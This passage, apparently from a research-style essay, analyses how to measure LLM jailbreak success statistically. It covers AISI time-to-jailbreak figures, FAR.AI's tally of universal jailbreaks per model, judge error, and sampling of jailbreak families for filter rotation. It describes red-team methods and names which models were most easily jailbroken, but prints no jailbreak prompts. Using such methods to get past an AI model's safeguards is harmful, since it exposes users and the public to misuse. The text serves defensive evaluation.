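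The comparison gives only one time for each system and omits the number of testers and attempts. If each time comes from a single search, luck could explain much of the difference. For example, if every minute of searching had the same chance of success, two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time, and the 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 1 to about 1,600. Real searches are probably less erratic, and the need for a new jailbreak is separate evidence that the safeguards had improved. But the figure of 40 is very uncertain, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* goes too far in presenting it as an improvement "between model generations".

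The time a jailbreak takes depends on the type of request almost as much as on the system. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team later got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This is a little less than the seven hours in the earlier comparison, but the requests were about hacking instead of biology, so it does not show that safeguards had become weaker.

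Search times help a developer judge how hard its safeguards are to break, but they don't show which jailbreak families attackers are using.

### Testing 1,500 jailbreaks on each model

FAR.AI ran a much larger and better documented test in June and July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four flagship models and three earlier models from the same companies. The team assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500.

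The researchers had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas such as biology and cybersecurity. They first tried every jailbreak on eight requests per area, which took 60,000 prompts for each model. Jailbreaks that worked on at least half of the eight went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72. Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in an area. These are the results for the flagship models:

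| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The random sample is large enough to separate Grok from Gemini, because the 95% intervals for their percentages, about 5% to 8% and 1% to 3%, don't overlap. But finding no universal jailbreaks in a sample of 1,000 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so very roughly 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist for Claude Fable 5 without the test finding one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that finding no universal jailbreak in the test does not certify a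 model as secure.

The costs also depend on how they are calculated. Dividing FAR.AI's spending by the number of jailbreaks found makes cybersecurity the cheapest area in which to break Grok 4.5, at $24 per jailbreak. A second calculation discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. It gives $206 for cybersecurity, the highest cost among the four areas in which Grok failed. The models rank in the same order under both calculations.

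With the same building blocks, the expert's choices raised the success rate 12-fold on Grok and 26-fold on Gemini, so the result of a red-team test depends heavily on who chooses the attempts. But the weakest models and areas were mostly the same in the random and expert sets, so a developer could use either set to decide where to strengthen its safeguards.

A defender could not use either set to estimate the mix of families among attackers, because Timm and colleagues fixed each strategy's share in advance, spreading both sets about evenly over 23 basic strategies. They also adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because developers patch the exact wording of popular prompts. They left out attacks that adjust to the model's answers. These choices are sensible for finding weaknesses, but many real attackers just paste in a prompt they have found.

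### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose a red team makes 100 independent attempts and five succeed. The 95% interval for the true success rate is about 2% to 11%, so the defender cannot tell whether one in 50 or one in nine attempts would succeed.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning comparisons. For two separate groups of attempts with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is

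n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. Telling a success rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 430 attempts in each group, and telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300.

Large changes are much easier to detect. If a filter used to let through 5% of a family's attempts and now lets through 50%, roughly a dozen attempts before and a dozen after would usually reveal it, so a red team needs few attempts to check whether a patch still works. Miller also recommends asking both systems the same questions and comparing the answers pair by pair, which removes some of the variation. A developer could do this by replaying saved jailbreaks with the filter on and off.

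Miller's usual method for error bars assumes that a sample average follows a bell curve. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this assumption for large samples, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the method works badly for small ones. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. When no attacks succeed, the method gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the defender were certain that no attack could work. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions. For no successes in 100 attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

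If a jailbreak never succeeds in a test, the upper limit on its success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. For 300 failed attempts the limit is 1%, because a jailbreak that works 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row. A service that receives a million such attempts could still have 10,000 successes.

### Why ten testers are worth at most 50 attempts

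These sample sizes assume that each attempt is independent, but one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. Someone who is good at role-play will probably try many versions of it. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of attempts by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per tester, and ρ is the correlation between two attempts by the same tester. ρ is 0 if a tester's attempts are no more alike than attempts by different testers, and 1 if all of a tester's attempts have the same result.

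Suppose ten testers make 20 attempts each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, so the 200 attempts give only as much information as about 42 independent ones. If the same ten people make 1,000 attempts in total, that number rises only to about 48, and it can't exceed 50 however many attempts they make. Recruiting more people works much better, since 200 attempts split among 100 testers would give as much information as about 167 independent ones.

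The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured such correlations in ordinary AI tests. The typical figure was about 0.03 for software tasks from the same code repository and about 0.74 for maths problems made from the same template. Automated red-teaming can produce thousands of variations on one jailbreak, so its correlation may be closer to the maths figure.

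Ignoring the correlation makes a test look far more precise than it is. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from 10 templates instead of 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals then contained the true score only about half the time.

Miller recommends adjusting error bars for groups of related questions, and found that the adjustment could triple their width. But it is less reliable when there are few groups. Qiu tested a method that resampled whole templates, and with ten templates its intervals contained the true score 85% of the time instead of 95%. Estimating the correlation from earlier tests worked better. A developer with only a few red-teamers could make this estimate from its records of previous rounds.

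### A judge can double a low success rate

Red teams often use a language model to judge whether an attack has succeeded, because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how the judge's mistakes affect the result:

measured rate = (share of successes detected × true rate) + (share of failures miscounted × (1 − true rate))

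Timm and colleagues compared FAR.AI's automated judge with human labels for 600 answers. The judge missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If the true success rate is 2%, the judge correctly counts about 1.5% of all attempts as successes and wrongly counts another 2.3%. The measured rate is then 3.8%, nearly double the true rate, and about 60% of the recorded successes are false.

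The 2.3% may overstate how often the judge counts failures as successes in ordinary use, because for two of the models the researchers deliberately chose about equal numbers of answers that the judge had counted as successes and as failures. In random samples from two stronger models, the judge made two such mistakes in 200 answers. But even if it miscounts only 1% of failures, a true success rate of 1% would appear as about 1.8%.

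When attacks usually succeed, the judge's other mistake, missing successes, matters more. If it misses 23.6% of successes whatever the attack, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests will seem to work on about 69%. That is below FAR.AI's threshold of 75%, so the test may have missed some universal jailbreaks, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge.

A defender can estimate the true success rate from the measured one only if they know the judge's error rates fairly precisely. The 95% interval for the share of failures that FAR.AI's judge miscounts as successes is 1.1% to 4.4%. With a measured success rate of 3.8%, that uncertainty alone means the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3.6%.

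Comparing two families is even harder if the judge makes different mistakes on each. FAR.AI's judge missed a third of successes in biology but 11% in cybersecurity. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the average measured rates are 46% and 60%. If a judge had trouble reading coded answers, coded jailbreaks could seem less successful than they are.

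The judge's errors are especially likely to matter for jailbreaks that no filter blocks. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out that a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly without being effective, because both fail on the same answers. A defender using such a filter would record no successes from the one family of jailbreaks that was getting through.

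### When are two success rates comparable?

Even with a perfect judge, some success rates would not be comparable. Researchers often report the share of harmful requests that produced at least one forbidden answer, instead of the share of attempts that did. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier paper had given its own jailbreak method 392 attempts per request and a rival method only one. That paper reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for the rival, and concluded that its own was more effective.

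Chouldechova and colleagues also asked an older Llama model 160 supposedly harmful questions without any jailbreak. They tried each question 50 times, using a setting that makes answers more random, and at least one try succeeded on 83% of the questions. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods reported an 88% success rate for the best method on the same model, though it used a different judge. Some of the 160 questions were hardly harmful, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

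They recommend specifying in advance what counts as success, which requests matter and what attackers can do, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and method. For rotation, the defender would also have to use the same requests, number of tries and judge in every test. Otherwise, the defender could mistake a change in the test for a change in the attackers.

### Estimating families that nobody has seen

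Small samples often miss rare families. A family that accounts for 1% of attempts has a 61% chance of being absent from a random sample of 50 attempts and a 13% chance of being absent from a sample of 200.

A defender can still estimate how much is missing. The Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed, uses the families that appear exactly once:

share of attempts from unseen families ≈ families seen once/attempts sampled

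If 200 randomly sampled jailbreaks include four families that appear only once, unseen families probably account for about 2% of attempts. This is because when many families appear only once, others have probably been missed. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the unseen families are.

Comparing two red teams' findings gives a rough estimate of the number of families. Suppose one team finds 20, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's families, so if the teams searched independently and all families were equally easy to find, it has probably found half of all families. That makes about 30 in total, of which the two teams have found 25.

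But red teams read the same papers and forums, so they tend to find the same families. Their lists therefore overlap more, which makes the estimated total too low. Both methods also extrapolate only from the sample. Good–Turing, applied to red-team attempts, estimates what the red team might try next, so it could miss a jailbreak that a few attackers are keeping secret.

### Steering a cycle with imperfect measurements

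Suppose the defender has solved these problems and can draw a random sample of successful and failed jailbreak attempts from real traffic. How large would the sample have to be for the defender to decide when to switch filters?

In the unstable cancer example, each cycle enlarged any deviation from the planned mix about 1.6 times. Correcting the mix after each cycle stops deviations from compounding, but the defender also corrects for errors in the measurement. If a sample puts B's share at 14% when it is really 10%, the defender will try to remove four percentage points that are not there. The cycle then enlarges this mistake like any other deviation, leaving B about 6.4 points below the plan. With full correction, the spread around the plan therefore settles at

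√[(1.6 × standard error)² + (new noise)²]

The new noise in the cancer example was 0.040 per cycle. With 50 sampled jailbreaks and a 10% share, the standard error is 0.042, which gives a spread of about 0.079. The table compares this with the fixed schedule that Dua and colleagues simulated. The table treats the mix as a single share, so it is only a rough guide.

| Cycles completed | Fixed schedule | Corrected using 50 jailbreaks | Corrected using 600 jailbreaks |
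|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.079 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.112 | 0.079 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.261 | 0.079 | 0.045 |

Correcting based on 50 jailbreaks is slightly worse than the fixed schedule after two cycles and much better after five. The comparison favors the fixed schedule because it assumes the defender knew the starting mix exactly. If the defender had also estimated the starting mix from 50 jailbreaks, the fixed schedule's spread would be about 0.13 after two cycles and 0.22 after three.

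With about 150 randomly sampled jailbreaks per cycle, the measurement error is no larger than the cycle's own noise. With about 600, it is half as large. Sampling many more helps little, since even 2,400 would reduce the total spread only from 0.045 to 0.041.

If attempts by the same red-teamer have a correlation of 0.2, ten red-teamers could never produce the equivalent of 150 independent attempts, however many each made, even if their choices matched those of attackers. Reaching 150 would take 36 red-teamers making 20 attempts each.

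When the sample is small, the defender does slightly better by removing only part of the apparent deviation. With 50 jailbreaks, removing about three-quarters of it gives a spread of about 0.071, compared with 0.079 for removing all of it. Removing less than about 38% would let deviations grow.

In a stable cycle, corrections based on a very small sample can do more harm than good. If the cycle multiplies deviations by 0.8 and has the same noise, its spread settles at about 0.067 without correction. Fully correcting the estimated deviation after each cycle reduces the spread when the sample contains 50 jailbreaks, but increases it when the sample contains fewer than about 20.

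A good measurement could also reveal that a family no filter blocks was spreading, but the defender would need a patch to stop it.

### Finding the jailbreaks in real traffic

A random sample of jailbreaks is hard to get because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak attempt, the defender must read about 50,000 requests to find 50 attempts and about 600,000 to find 600. People could not read that many for every cycle.

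A detector can narrow the search for jailbreaks, but it also skews the sample toward the families it catches best. Suppose it catches every jailbreak and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, the rate at which Piet and colleagues set their detector. If 1,000 of a million requests are jailbreaks, it would flag all of them along with 999 harmless requests, and reviewers would still have to separate the two. A real detector also misses some jailbreaks. If families A and B are equally common, and it catches 95% of A and 20% of B, then B will make up only 17% of the jailbreaks it finds.

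The defender could correct this by also checking a small random sample of the requests that the detector did not flag. But if reviewers check one in 1,000 of these requests, each jailbreak they find from B adds 1,000 to B's estimated total. The estimate would then depend heavily on whether they happened to find none, one or two.

### The mix can change before the defender acts

Collecting and judging a sample takes time, and the mix of attacks may change in the meantime. Suppose the ratio of family B attacks to all others doubles every week. A sample correctly shows B's share as 10%, but the defender takes a week to analyse it and switch filters, by which time B's share is about 18%. The eight-point error from the delay is almost twice the standard error of a sample of 50, and a larger sample would not reduce it.

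Random drift has a similar effect. If B's share typically moves three percentage points in either direction between the test and the switch, the spread with 600 sampled jailbreaks rises from 0.045 to about 0.065. This removes more than half of the advantage that a sample of 600 has over a sample of 50 without drift.

The system under test can change too. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update and patch models without announcing it, so researchers may not know which version they are testing. An outside red team that finds fewer successes in July than in June might be seeing a new patch, a change in its own methods or sampling error. The developer at least knows when it patched its own model. FAR.AI tested the seven models in two separate weeks, a fortnight apart. Jailbreaks for commercial models on the cybercrime forums usually lasted less than a fortnight.

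Pooling several weeks of data makes the sample larger but also older. If the defender samples 50 jailbreaks a week while B's ratio to the others doubles weekly, four weeks of data give 200 jailbreaks and a smaller standard error. But when B's true share has reached 10%, the pooled estimate would be only about 5%, B's average share over those four weeks.
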